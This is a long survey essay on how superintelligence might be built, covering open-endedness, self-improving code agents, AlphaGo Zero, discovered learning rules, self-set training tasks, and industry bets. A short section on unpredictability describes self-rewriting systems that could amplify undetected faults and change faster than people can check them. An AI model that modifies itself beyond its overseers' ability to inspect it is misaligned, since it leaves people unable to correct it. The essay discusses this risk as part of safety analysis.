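A program that printed ever stranger but related patterns could be novel and learnable without getting better at anything. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) therefore propose a test based on reward. The *bit-equivalent* of a given average reward is the amount of information about the environment an agent needs to earn it. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards whose bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time.

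Choosing the best of eight slot machines is not open-ended, because three bits are enough to identify any of them. Zhu and Van Roy also describe an open-ended environment, which has infinitely many switches, each with a hidden value. The values average −1, but about 16% of them are positive. The agent can turn on any finite number of switches, and its reward is the sum of their values plus noise. However many good switches it has found, there are always more, and finding them takes new information.

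This definition ties open-endedness to improvement, but only by assuming a fixed reward, which Weinbaum and Veitas wanted to avoid. Hughes and colleagues could also reply that their observer chooses what to measure. If the observer cares only about winning at Go, strange moves that don't affect the chance of winning are not novel. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) looks for a measure of progress that needs no fixed goal, and suggests asking whether a system can build a growing variety of things from a smaller set of reusable parts.

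### Why progress stalls

Pelleriti and colleagues found that most runs improved in one or a few lucky jumps and then stopped improving. About 30% of the lines of code that the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted. The systems spent most of their effort adjusting numbers, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to help. In the mathematical tasks, the best program after 100 rounds of search was typically only six generations from the starting one, so most of the programs produced did not lead to the best one. Longer runs might do better, but the repeated code suggests that more time alone would not be enough.

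*A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that strong open-endedness requires a system to change the rules that determine what it can reach, not just explore what the existing rules allow. POET clearly fails this test. The Darwin Gödel Machine can write any program, but its language model and tests stay the same, so it passes only in a limited way.

*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) argues more generally that because every physical system is finite, no single machine can be an unlimited source of novelty, and any unlimited supply must come from outside it. The same is true of a single person. People get new ideas from each other and from the world, and a machine that runs experiments or works with other machines could do so too. Finiteness is therefore no reason to expect machines to stop improving at or below the human level.

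### Unpredictability as a safety problem

An open-ended system is unpredictable by definition, and it often has no fixed objective for people to inspect or correct. If it also rewrites itself and its tests leave out safety, Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn, each generation could amplify faults that the tests do not detect. *Hyperagents* adds that self-rewriting systems might change faster than people can check them. Both teams ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and recorded every change, but they do not expect these precautions to be enough for much more capable systems.

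Hughes and colleagues see learnability as part of the answer, because people can supervise a system that they can keep learning from. But learnability only means that people's predictions improve as they see more artifacts, and novelty means something less predictable is always still to come. If that is a dangerous technology or a flaw in the system's own code, people may understand it only after it has done harm.

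## Systems designed to learn without human knowledge

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine rely on language models, so they start with a lot of human knowledge. Other researchers have tried to build systems that start with almost none. The best evidence that this can work is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. It had learned first from human games and then from self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play alone. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that human data can be expensive or unreliable and may also limit what a system learns.

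AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a tree search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate, from −1 to 1, of who will win. The search uses these numbers to look ahead. Training repeats the following steps.

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of play to a new position and uses the network to evaluate it.
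2. The program favours the moves that the search explored most. These are usually much better than the network's own first guesses.
3. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the actual results.
5. If the new network wins more than 55% of 400 games against the best one so far, it replaces it.

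A better network makes the next search stronger, and a stronger search gives the network better moves to learn from. The process can start from random play because the rules determine the result of any finished game. Even bad games therefore contain some information about which positions tend to win.

At each point in a simulation, the search follows the move with the highest total of *Q*, its average evaluation so far, and a bonus:

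*U* = *c* × *P* × √(total visits) / (1 + *N*)

*P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of visits to that move, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. Move A has a probability of 0.7, 90 visits and an average of 0.5. Move B has a probability of 0.3, 10 visits and an average of 0.4. A's total is 0.5 + 0.08 = 0.58, and B's is 0.4 + 0.27 = 0.67, so the search tries B next even though A has the higher average. If B turns out well and gets 1,200 of the 1,600 visits, training can move the network from 70% for A towards 75% for B.

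The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and played 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it defeated AlphaGo Lee 100–0. A version with a larger network trained for 40 days and played 29 million games. It beat AlphaGo Master, which had won 60–0 against top professionals online, by 89 games to 11.

| Program | Learned from human games | Elo rating |
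|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| The same AlphaGo Zero network without search | No | 3,055 |

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was greedily capturing stones, as human beginners do. It later found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and then came to prefer previously unknown variations. But it did not learn everything in the order people do. Ladders, a simple kind of capturing sequence, are among the first things people learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training.

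### What the matches show about human data

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human Go players. Its 60.4% accuracy was a record, and it predicted professional moves better than the self-taught network did. But the self-taught player beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training.

This is good evidence that imitation alone can only produce a limited level of play. It does not show that starting with human games is harmful, because the human-trained network never went on to practise against itself. AlphaGo Master started with human games and then practised against itself, using the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero, and it still lost to AlphaGo Zero. But Master also used handcrafted features that AlphaGo Zero lacked, so the match did not isolate the effect of human games.

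The 100–0 result is even harder to attribute to the lack of human data. In separate tests, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging AlphaGo's two networks into one added about 600 more. Much of AlphaGo Zero's lead over AlphaGo Lee could therefore have come from better engineering. The results show that a program can reach superhuman Go without human games, but not that human games hold a program back.

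### Why Go suited this method

Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can compute the position after any move and determine who won at the end. A computer can also simulate games quickly. If each of the 4.9 million games had taken a day, as many laboratory experiments do, playing them one after another would have taken over 13,000 years.

AlphaGo Zero also started with some human knowledge. Silver and colleagues list what they built in: the rules and scoring, a network shaped to fit the 19 × 19 board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value. According to *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), the psychologist Gary Marcus called the system a hybrid of learning and prior human knowledge, and pointed out that it could not handle variations of the game without more training. People also designed the search, and without it the final network was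 weaker than AlphaGo Fan.

Later programs needed less help. AlphaZero used the same method for chess and shogi as well as Go. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, learned without predefined rules. MuZero searches using a model of the game that it learns for itself, although it still needs a real game to practise on. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) removed search from training. Their program, QZero, reached about the level of the original AlphaGo after five months on only seven graphics processors.

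In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would work on other structured problems, such as protein folding. DeepMind later predicted protein structures with AlphaFold, but AlphaFold learned from structures that scientists had spent decades measuring. Proteins have no equivalent of a game's rules that a program could use to check millions of guesses overnight.

### Learning rules discovered by a machine

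AlphaGo Zero found its own moves using a learning method that people designed. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) automated part of the design of such methods with DiscoRL, published in *Nature*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, experts write an *update rule*, the equations that turn experience into changes to an agent's network. In DiscoRL, the update rule is a neural network that starts out random.

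Many agents, each in its own game, learn by following the current rule. The system then calculates how a small change to the rule would have affected the agents' rewards, and changes the rule in the direction that would have raised them. After many repetitions, researchers can stop changing the rule and use it to train new agents in other games.

The first discovered rule, Disco57, came from 57 Atari games and also worked in games that looked quite different and had different controls. A second, Disco103, came from 103 environments. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL matched or outperformed the best existing methods on several challenging benchmarks, and that more varied environments produced better rules. Agents using the rule also learned to make predictions whose meaning nobody had specified, some of which anticipated large rewards.

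Independent tests have had more mixed results. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) trained small agents on six standard tasks, and Disco103 outscored DQN, an older human-designed method, on only two. The agents were much smaller than those in the original work and had far less practice, so these results may be weak evidence of how the rule performs at full scale. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tested Disco103 on tasks that need cooperation. In a simulated kitchen, agents trained by a standard human-designed method scored 18.49 with their usual partners but only 2.99 with unfamiliar ones, while agents trained with Disco103 scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners. In a navigation task, Disco103 was behind after short training but ahead after training eight times as long.

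People still chose DiscoRL's games and had designed them for humans to play. Gaspard tried to remove this source of human knowledge by using random neural networks to decide what each action does and what reward it earns. On all 26 test games, including the six standard tasks, a rule trained on sixteen of these random games taught agents better than an untrained rule did. But it scored below DQN on all six standard tasks. Discovering Disco103 took 2,048 processor cores running for 60 hours, and Gaspard had only eight graphics processors, so it is unclear whether the random games or the limited computing power held the rule back.

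### Models that set their own tasks

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied self-play to language models. One model invents programming puzzles and solves them, and a Python interpreter checks the answers.

Each puzzle has a program, an input and an output. For example, the program might double a number and add one, so an input of 5 gives 11. The model may have to work out the output from the program and the input, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from several examples and a short description.

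The model earns a reward for each puzzle it solves. It also earns one for inventing a puzzle of useful difficulty:

reward for inventing = 1 − (share of attempts that succeed)

The reward is zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Otherwise it equals the share of attempts that fail, so a puzzle that the model solves once in eight tries gets 0.875, and one that it solves half the time gets 0.5. This pushes the model towards puzzles that are hard but still possible, much as POET kept obstacle courses that were neither too easy nor too hard.

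A 7-billion-parameter model's average score on tests of mathematics and programming rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on programs. The best comparable model, which had trained on human-made problems, scored 48.6 overall.

The "zero" in Absolute Zero refers only to the practice tasks. The models had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code, and that training seems to have mattered a great deal. Scores rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion, so the models that began with more ability gained more. Absolute Zero shows that a model can improve without human-made practice tasks, but not that it can do without human knowledge.

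Training on self-set tasks also develops some abilities better than others. *SE-Bench* (2026) reports that Absolute Zero scored zero on a test of absorbing new knowledge from software documentation. A model that learned by imitating correct solutions to its own exercises scored 22.5%, which suggests that the exercises were good enough and the reinforcement learning caused the failure. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) reports a more encouraging result on AppWorld, a test of agents that use simulated apps. A model trained on self-set tasks scored 59.67, close to the 62.65 achieved by training on human-made ones.

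AlphaGo Zero kept improving for 40 days, but language models that set their own tasks often stop improving or get worse. In *G-Zero* (2026), an exploratory third round of training failed because the model's answers had become so short that a quality filter rejected all 1,994 candidate examples. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a subtler problem, in which a model keeps producing questions that look different but train the same skill.

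*Survive or Collapse* (2026) found that training collapsed without a filter on the proposed tasks, whatever the reward. One reason is that some systems reward a model when its answers agree with each other, so consistent wrong answers to an ambiguous question can receive a higher reward than answers to a sound one. Go avoids this because its rules determine who won, and agreement between two copies of a program can't change the result. A survey of 1,250 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), likewise finds that self-improvement works best with formal checkers and worst when a model relies on its own assessment, which is another instance of the Evaluation Problem.

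### The Era of Experience

Silver and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, made the general case for learning from experience in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They describe AlphaZero as part of an era of simulation, which gave way to an era of human data and language models. They expect the next generation of agents to learn mostly from the results of their own actions in the real world.

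Such an agent would differ from a chatbot in four ways. It would learn continuously over months or years instead of starting over with each conversation. It would act through sensors, software and machines as well as through words. It could develop ways of reasoning that differ from human ones. And its rewards would come from measurable results rather than from a human rater, who can only judge whether its advice sounds sensible. A fitness assistant, for example, might be rewarded based on its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps.

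Silver and Sutton argue from history that AI should not simply copy human reasoning. A system trained to imitate the best thinkers of 5,000 years ago might have explained physics in terms of spirits, and one trained on those of 300 years ago would have used Newton's laws. To get further, either system would have to test its ideas against the world.

Under the essay's proposal, users would still set the agent's goals, and their feedback would correct rewards that led to unwanted behavior. The essay argues for learning from experience, but its evidence comes partly from a system that first learned from people. DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof, one of its main examples, started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

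It also proposes giving up one of the advantages that made AlphaGo Zero possible, the ability to play millions of games quickly. A fitness plan may take months to show results, and it can't be tried millions of times on the same person. Agents could share what they learn from many users, but they would still need to learn much more from each attempt than AlphaGo Zero learned from each game.

### Ineffable Intelligence

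Fortune (2026) reported in January that Silver had left Google DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, in London. Its stated mission, quoted in Morningstar's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission*, is to "make first contact with superintelligence". It plans to do so by building a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, from basic movement to major intellectual breakthroughs. Huang and Lin, who are among the company's investors, add in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that there will be no pretraining.

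This is almost the purest form of the design claim, and it is much more ambitious than AlphaGo Zero. Go has a small world to practise in and an obvious reward. A superlearner would need a world rich enough to contain all knowledge, and a reward that leads from learning to walk to discovering new physics. Evolution and human culture produced something like this, but it took a very long time and a vast number of individuals.

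In June 2026, Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Ineffable does not appear to have published experimental results yet, so the evidence for its approach is mainly Silver's earlier work.

### Oak Lab and the big world hypothesis

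Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab in Toronto. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, Sutton considers current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and thinks it needs fundamentally new ideas. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that the lab aims to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

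The lab's central idea is the big world hypothesis, which holds that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so no agent can learn everything it might need in advance. Javed presented it in a 2023 talk, summarised in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023). A delivery robot that could store a map of only ten streets in a city of thousands would soon be lost, whichever ten it memorised before setting out. It would do better to keep replacing old streets with the ones around it. *The World Is Bigger!* develops the idea mathematically for agents that are themselves part of their environment. Such an agent is limited relative to the world however much capacity it has.

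On this view, a model that stops learning when its developers release it has a basic flaw. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that the two founders also call synthetic data "a big mistake" because a simulator is much simpler than the world.

The hypothesis is plausible, but it supports continual learning more than learning without human data. A language model that kept updating itself after release would be consistent with the hypothesis, even if it was first trained on everything people have written. Current models can also look up new information without changing their weights, just as the robot could download data about each street when it got there. This helps with missing facts, but it is less clear that it can replace learning a new skill.

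Sutton proposes the OaK architecture, which learns a model of the world and uses it to plan. According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), every part of the system keeps learning, and every adjustable weight learns its own step size, which is how much it changes with new experience. The system also keeps creating abstractions in five stages. A household robot, for instance, might notice that a room can be light or dark, set itself the task of making the room light, learn to reach the switch, learn what usually happens when it does so, and use that knowledge to plan. No human has to name the concept of a light switch at any stage, so OaK, if it works, is one answer to the abstraction barrier.

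Oak Lab does not appear to have published results for the complete design either, but Sutton has helped to test one of the ideas behind it. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of image-sorting tasks. Standard networks gradually lost the ability to learn. In an earlier version of the work, their accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Continual backpropagation, which resets a few little-used units at a time, preserved the ability to learn. Sutton thinks the ideas behind this method can also cure catastrophic forgetting, a different failure in which new learning erases old knowledge. However, a network that stays good at learning new tasks may still forget old ones.

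### Designs that start from a theory

An older tradition starts from a theory of what intelligence is or of how a mind could improve itself. These designs vary in how precisely they are specified, and only some have led to working programs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea of a *seed AI* in the early 2000s. A seed AI must understand its own design well enough to improve it, and each improvement should make the next one easier to find. It does not have to match humans at first. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* describes a mind with five layers: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. The description is too general to program from, and nobody has built a seed AI based on it. Yudkowsky also drew heavily on human psychology, using human minds as a guide without copying them.

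Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003), the theoretical forerunner of the Darwin Gödel Machine, has a program that works on its current task and a second part that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, code, goals and the information it has about its environment. It rewrites itself only when it can prove that switching to the new code now will bring more expected reward than keeping the old code and continuing to search, which might find a better rewrite later. The same rule applies to changes to the proof search itself.

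The guarantee depends on the axioms, and nobody can write down axioms that describe the real world in enough detail. Requiring proof can also rule out useful changes. A programmer may have good evidence that a new search method works better but be unable to prove it, and a Gödel machine would have to reject that method unless its axioms allowed a proof about the expected benefit. Researchers have worked on how to implement the design, but no full Gödel machine has improved itself on a task of practical importance.

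AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, requires two impossible calculations, but it has led to programs that can run. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), Joel Veness and colleagues, including Hutter and Silver, replaced both calculations. Their agent considers only models that predict the next piece of data from a limited stretch of recent history, and it samples possible futures with a tree search similar to AlphaGo's.

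The same program learned several small games without being told the rules, including noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker, and rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent. In a simplified Pac-Man, where it could sense only part of the maze, it learned to find food and avoid ghosts but did not learn to chase them when they became vulnerable. This was general learning, but on a very small scale. Because its models use only recent history, the agent also cannot learn patterns that depend on earlier events, and so it loses much of AIXI's universality.

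Karl Friston and colleagues start from neuroscience and physics in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022). They describe intelligence as gathering evidence for one's own model of the world. An agent does this by keeping a quantity called *free energy* low:

free energy = complexity − accuracy

Accuracy measures how well the agent's beliefs explain what it senses, and complexity measures how far those beliefs have moved from what it believed before. Someone who hears a noise in the attic might explain it equally well by a mouse or a burglar, but believing it was a mouse requires a smaller change of belief. The agent chooses actions in a similar way, favoring those it expects to bring about what it prefers and reduce its uncertainty.

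Friston and colleagues expect the most advanced intelligence to come from a network of many such agents, including people, who share their beliefs through a common language. Their paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiments. AXIOM (2025), a later system from a team that included Friston, uses some of the same principles. It learned ten simple video games, which the team had designed for the purpose, within 10,000 steps each. That is far less practice than AlphaGo Zero's millions of games, but the games were far easier than Go, and AXIOM's designers had built in the assumption that the world consists of separate objects that move and collide.

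## Whether to start from foundations or extend human-level AI

AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human Go player without studying human games, but no system that started without human data has come close to human ability across many fields. So the case for building superintelligence this way depends more on argument than on results.

### The design argument

1. Human level is an arbitrary target.
2. Systems that people build to match it inherit human limits.
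3. A system designed without those limits could exceed humans from the start.
4. Therefore people should design superintelligence directly, without building human-level AI first.

Premise 1 is right that human level is an arbitrary place to stop. It is less arbitrary as a milestone, because a machine that reached it could take over the work of human AI researchers, while a weaker one could only help them. Human level is also the only level of general intelligence that engineers already know to be possible.

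Premise 2 treats the goal of matching human ability as a limit on what a system can do. Engineers set out to match people at arithmetic, yet calculators don't make human mistakes such as forgetting to carry the one. The premise is more plausible for systems that learn from human data, but such systems produced the mathematical results of 2026, which went beyond what people had worked out. The abstraction barrier, if it exists, might still hold these systems back in sciences that start from raw measurements.

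A better argument for premise 2 draws on Genewein and colleagues' discussion of *inductive biases*, the assumptions that let a system learn from limited data. A program that assumes every relationship is a straight line can learn one from a few points, but it will never fit a curve, however much computing power it gets. Human data could teach a model assumptions that help it at first and limit it later.

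The same point weakens premise 3. Every practical system needs some assumptions, so a fresh design would replace human limits with others nobody has discovered yet. "From the start" is also too strong. AlphaGo Zero's first moves were random, and even AIXI starts with no information about its world.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. They establish that a fresh design could exceed humans, but not that it would do so sooner, go further or be safer than an extension of human-level AI. For example, if a fresh design had a 20% chance of reaching superintelligence within ten years and extension had a 50% chance, the premises could all be true and extension would still be the better choice for anyone who wanted it soon. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that people should build superintelligence at all. The existence claim is only that there is a level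 above human intelligence to reach, so it supports neither that assumption nor the preference for a fresh design.

### Four pathways from AGI

The most detailed case for extension is the DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues. It describes four ways to get from AGI to ASI.

| Pathway | How it would work | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Bigger models, more data and more computing power, in training and in use | How much ability each increase buys |
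| Paradigm shift | New architectures or ways of learning | Nobody can predict breakthroughs |
| Collectives | Many AGIs working as an organisation or a market | Researchers understand large groups of agents poorly |
| Recursive improvement | AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI | Progress could explode or soon fade |

The pathways can be pursued together, and progress on one can help the others. For example, cheaper computing makes larger collectives possible, and a large collective of AI researchers might find a better architecture.

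Genewein and colleagues estimate that *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, hardware improves by a factor of about 1.5, spending grows by a factor of 2.5 and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined factor of roughly 11. Ten more years of tenfold growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion. They do not assume the trend will last that long, since money, energy or chips could run short.

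Research may also get harder as a field matures. Maintaining the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many more people takes years and costs a lot. If AI could do the research, tenfold annual growth in effective compute would be enough to run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months, although they would still have to wait for their experiments.

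The paradigm-shift pathway includes much of what supporters of a fresh design want, such as reinforcement learning from the start and explicit models of the world. Genewein and colleagues also say there is fairly broad agreement that today's standard recipe is not enough even for AGI. So the two camps disagree more about whether to add new ideas to existing systems or start again than about whether AI needs new ideas.

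Most of the report's authors work for Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells the kind of model that the extension route builds on. This is a reason to check their optimism about the route, but they discuss its possible bottlenecks as much as its promise.

### Whether a million human-level minds would be superhuman

Genewein and colleagues argue that superintelligence could emerge even if no single AI ever gets far beyond human level, because growing computing power would allow millions or billions of copies, each running many times faster than a person. They find it hard to deny that this would be the step from AGI to ASI.

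The numbers look favourable for extending human-level AI. Meeting the ASI standard requires doing about 200,000 expert-years of work in one year. A million expert-level copies running at ten times human speed would do ten million, or 50 times as much. The cost could also fall quickly. If running a fixed AI workload gets four times cheaper every year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about $240,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten.

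This calculation assumes copies of an expert, but Genewein and colleagues define AGI by the median human. A million people who cannot follow a proof will not find one by working together. The argument therefore works only if the first AGIs are well above the median in the subjects that matter. That seems likely, given how uneven current models' abilities are. Once one copy has learned a speciality, engineers can duplicate it.

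Some work also can't be fully divided among workers. Suppose that 5% of a project consists of steps that each depend on the one before. However many workers share the rest, they can finish at most 20 times faster than one worker. A team of 20,000 people already gets nearly all of that gain, so a million machines working at human speed would hardly beat them. If each machine thought ten times faster, they could finish in a tenth of the time.

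Genewein and colleagues think human groups outperform individuals because their members work in parallel and know different things. Copies of one model can clearly work in parallel, but it is unclear how much their knowledge differs, and they can share blind spots as well as skills. Today's AI teams gain mostly from working in parallel.

Machines would be easier to coordinate, though. A human chief executive needs layers of managers because no person can talk to 100,000 employees, but an AGI in that job more or less could.

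If the argument holds even for a good part of science and engineering, superintelligence requires enough computers and a good way to organise the work, but no new theory of intelligence.

### Letting human-level AI find the foundations

People could also extend AI to human level and then have it design the foundations. I. J. Good expected something like this in 1965.

Genewein and colleagues distinguish three kinds of recursive improvement by analogy with human history. *Genetic* improvement changes the AI's design, meaning its code, learning method or chips. *Memetic* improvement adds to what the AI can learn from, as books do for people. *Cooperative* improvement comes from dividing work, which frees resources for further specialisation. Einstein, for example, could not have worked out general relativity if he had spent his days farming, even with every physics book available.

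People cannot easily redesign their brains, so the second and third kinds of improvement account for most of the recent growth in human ability. AlphaZero became superhuman through memetic improvement alone, because its design stayed fixed while it learned from games against itself. If an AI developed a new theory of intelligence and built a successor from it, that would be genetic improvement. The successor would be designed from foundations, and people would have reached it by extending AGI.

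Some evidence, such as the learning rule that DiscoRL found, suggests that machines can do this kind of work. But when Epoch AI asked leading models to match a human training method they had not seen, the models fell far short.

The plan fails if current methods cannot produce an AI that can do good research. People would then have to find at least some of the new foundations themselves.

### Sutskever's case for a strong learner

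Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, thinks that current systems lack something fundamental. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, he predicted that existing methods would keep improving for a while and "then peter out". He was once more optimistic about them. In an earlier interview, *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)*, Patel asked him why predicting the next word could surpass human intelligence.

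Sutskever thinks the missing ingredient is the ability to generalise. He compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks today's models resemble the first.

One might answer that people learn quickly only because evolution prepared them. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. But mathematics and programming are far too recent, and people learn those reliably too. He concludes that humans probably have a better learning method, and that machines could have one as well. (He adds that neurons may do more computation than people think, which would make it harder to copy.)

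Sutskever also objects to AGI as a goal. The term caught on, he says, as a reaction to "narrow AI", such as chess programs that could do nothing else, and it suggests a finished system that can already do every job. By that standard "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn as they go. He would rather build something like a superintelligent 15-year-old, who knows little but could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. He expected a system that learns as well as a person, and then becomes superhuman, in 5 to 20 years.

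This supports premise 1 of the design argument less than it seems to. Sutskever rejects human *knowledge* as the target but keeps human *learning* as the standard, and he cites people as evidence that such a learner is possible. His approach also leads back to collectives. Patel pointed out that if copies of the learner each mastered a different job and then merged what they had learned, the merged system would in effect be superintelligent, even if it never improved its own design.

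AI's mathematical results since the interview do not refute his diagnosis, because he was trying to explain how models could do so well on hard tests and still fail at simple things. GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant. The model learned unfamiliar games more efficiently than typical people do, which suggests that the gap in generalisation has narrowed, at least for puzzles of that kind.

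### The straight shot

In 2024 Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) to build one product, a safe superintelligence, and sell nothing before it. People call this plan the "straight shot". The argument for it is that a company that sells products gets drawn into a race with its competitors and has to make difficult trade-offs. When Patel later asked in the interview whether this was still the plan, Sutskever said only "maybe". He said that development might take too long and that the world benefits from seeing powerful AI in use.

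He also argued that new ideas need less computing power than people assume. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that helped to start the deep-learning boom, ran on two graphics processors. The transformer is the design behind today's language models, and no experiment in the original paper on it used more than 64 processors. Patel replied that people were convinced by the transformer only as it kept working at larger and larger scales, and that a company with 50 promising ideas needs a way to find out which one will do the same.

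SSI now seems to want scale as well. *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its 'closely guarded research'* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that Nvidia agreed in July to invest $5 billion in SSI. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI planned to increase its computing power tenfold within a year.

Outsiders cannot judge SSI's technical approach. Sutskever told Patel that he has opinions about how to make machines generalise but cannot discuss them freely. According to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, SSI had published no research by late August, when there were unconfirmed reports that its first model was on the way. Sutskever also has a large financial interest in his forecast. SSI was raising money at a $32 billion valuation while it had no product, and such a company is worth much more if its rivals' methods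 are about to stall.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, want to replace AGI with a different goal. They argue that the field's goal must be achievable, consistent and measurable, and that every popular definition of AGI fails at least one of these tests. No system with finite resources can be good at all computable tasks. Matching humans is achievable, but they think calling that "general" is inconsistent.

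Their alternative, superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), is a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can learn useful tasks that humans cannot. They measure it by how fast it picks up new skills, since nobody could test every skill separately.

Learning speed alone is a poor measure. Suppose one system reaches a beginner's level at any game in an hour and never improves further, while another takes a week and then beats everyone. The first picks up new skills faster, but only the second fits the definition of SAI. A better measure would combine how fast a system learns with how skilled it becomes.

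Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that SAI has to specialise. A system that divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, and they doubt that the best AI for folding proteins will also be the best at folding laundry. But people care about a finite number of tasks, and practice at one can help with another, as they acknowledge. A single system can also contain specialised parts, or make copies of itself that each learn a different skill.

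They are sceptical of systems that write one token after another. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and the system never recovers, the chance that *n* tokens all stay on course is

(1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of making no errors is about 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the system never recovers from an error. Models can find and correct earlier mistakes, especially when a program checks their work, and some have written machine-checked proofs more than a million lines long.

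Goldfeder and colleagues favour *world models* that predict a compact description of what will happen next. Someone catching a ball needs to predict where it will land, not how every blade of grass behind it will look. One such design is JEPA, which LeCun has championed for years. He also has a commercial interest in world models through his start-up, AMI Labs.

None of this requires starting without human data. World models can learn from any data with some structure, including videos and text that people made. Goldfeder and colleagues also reject the idea of one best architecture, so their paper supports trying many approaches more than it supports committing to a fresh start.

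Other researchers keep the term AGI but define it by adaptation, so researchers seem to agree more on what to build than on what to call it. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) uses the term for a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that aiming directly at AGI is premature because most of its open problems are failures to adapt, and that the way to reach AGI is to work on adaptation.

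### What the bitter lesson supports

Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that, in the long run, AI methods that make good use of growing computing power beat methods built on human knowledge. In chess, a standard example, researchers spent years trying to give programs a grandmaster's understanding, but those programs lost to ones that relied on massive search.

Supporters of both routes cite Sutton's essay. Those who favor extension argue that language models improve predictably with more computing power, so developers should keep adding it. Genewein and colleagues describe learning as a search through possible explanations and planning as a search through possible futures, so more computing power means more search and perhaps more intelligence. Those who favor a fresh start argue that human text is itself a store of human knowledge, so language models are the latest systems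 to rely on it. Sutton's Oak Lab aims instead to build agents that learn from experience.

Both readings are reasonable because a language model relies on a general method that scales and applies that method to what people already know. The lesson doesn't settle which feature will matter more. It is also a claim about the long run, so extending human-level AI could reach superintelligence first even if learning from experience eventually works better.

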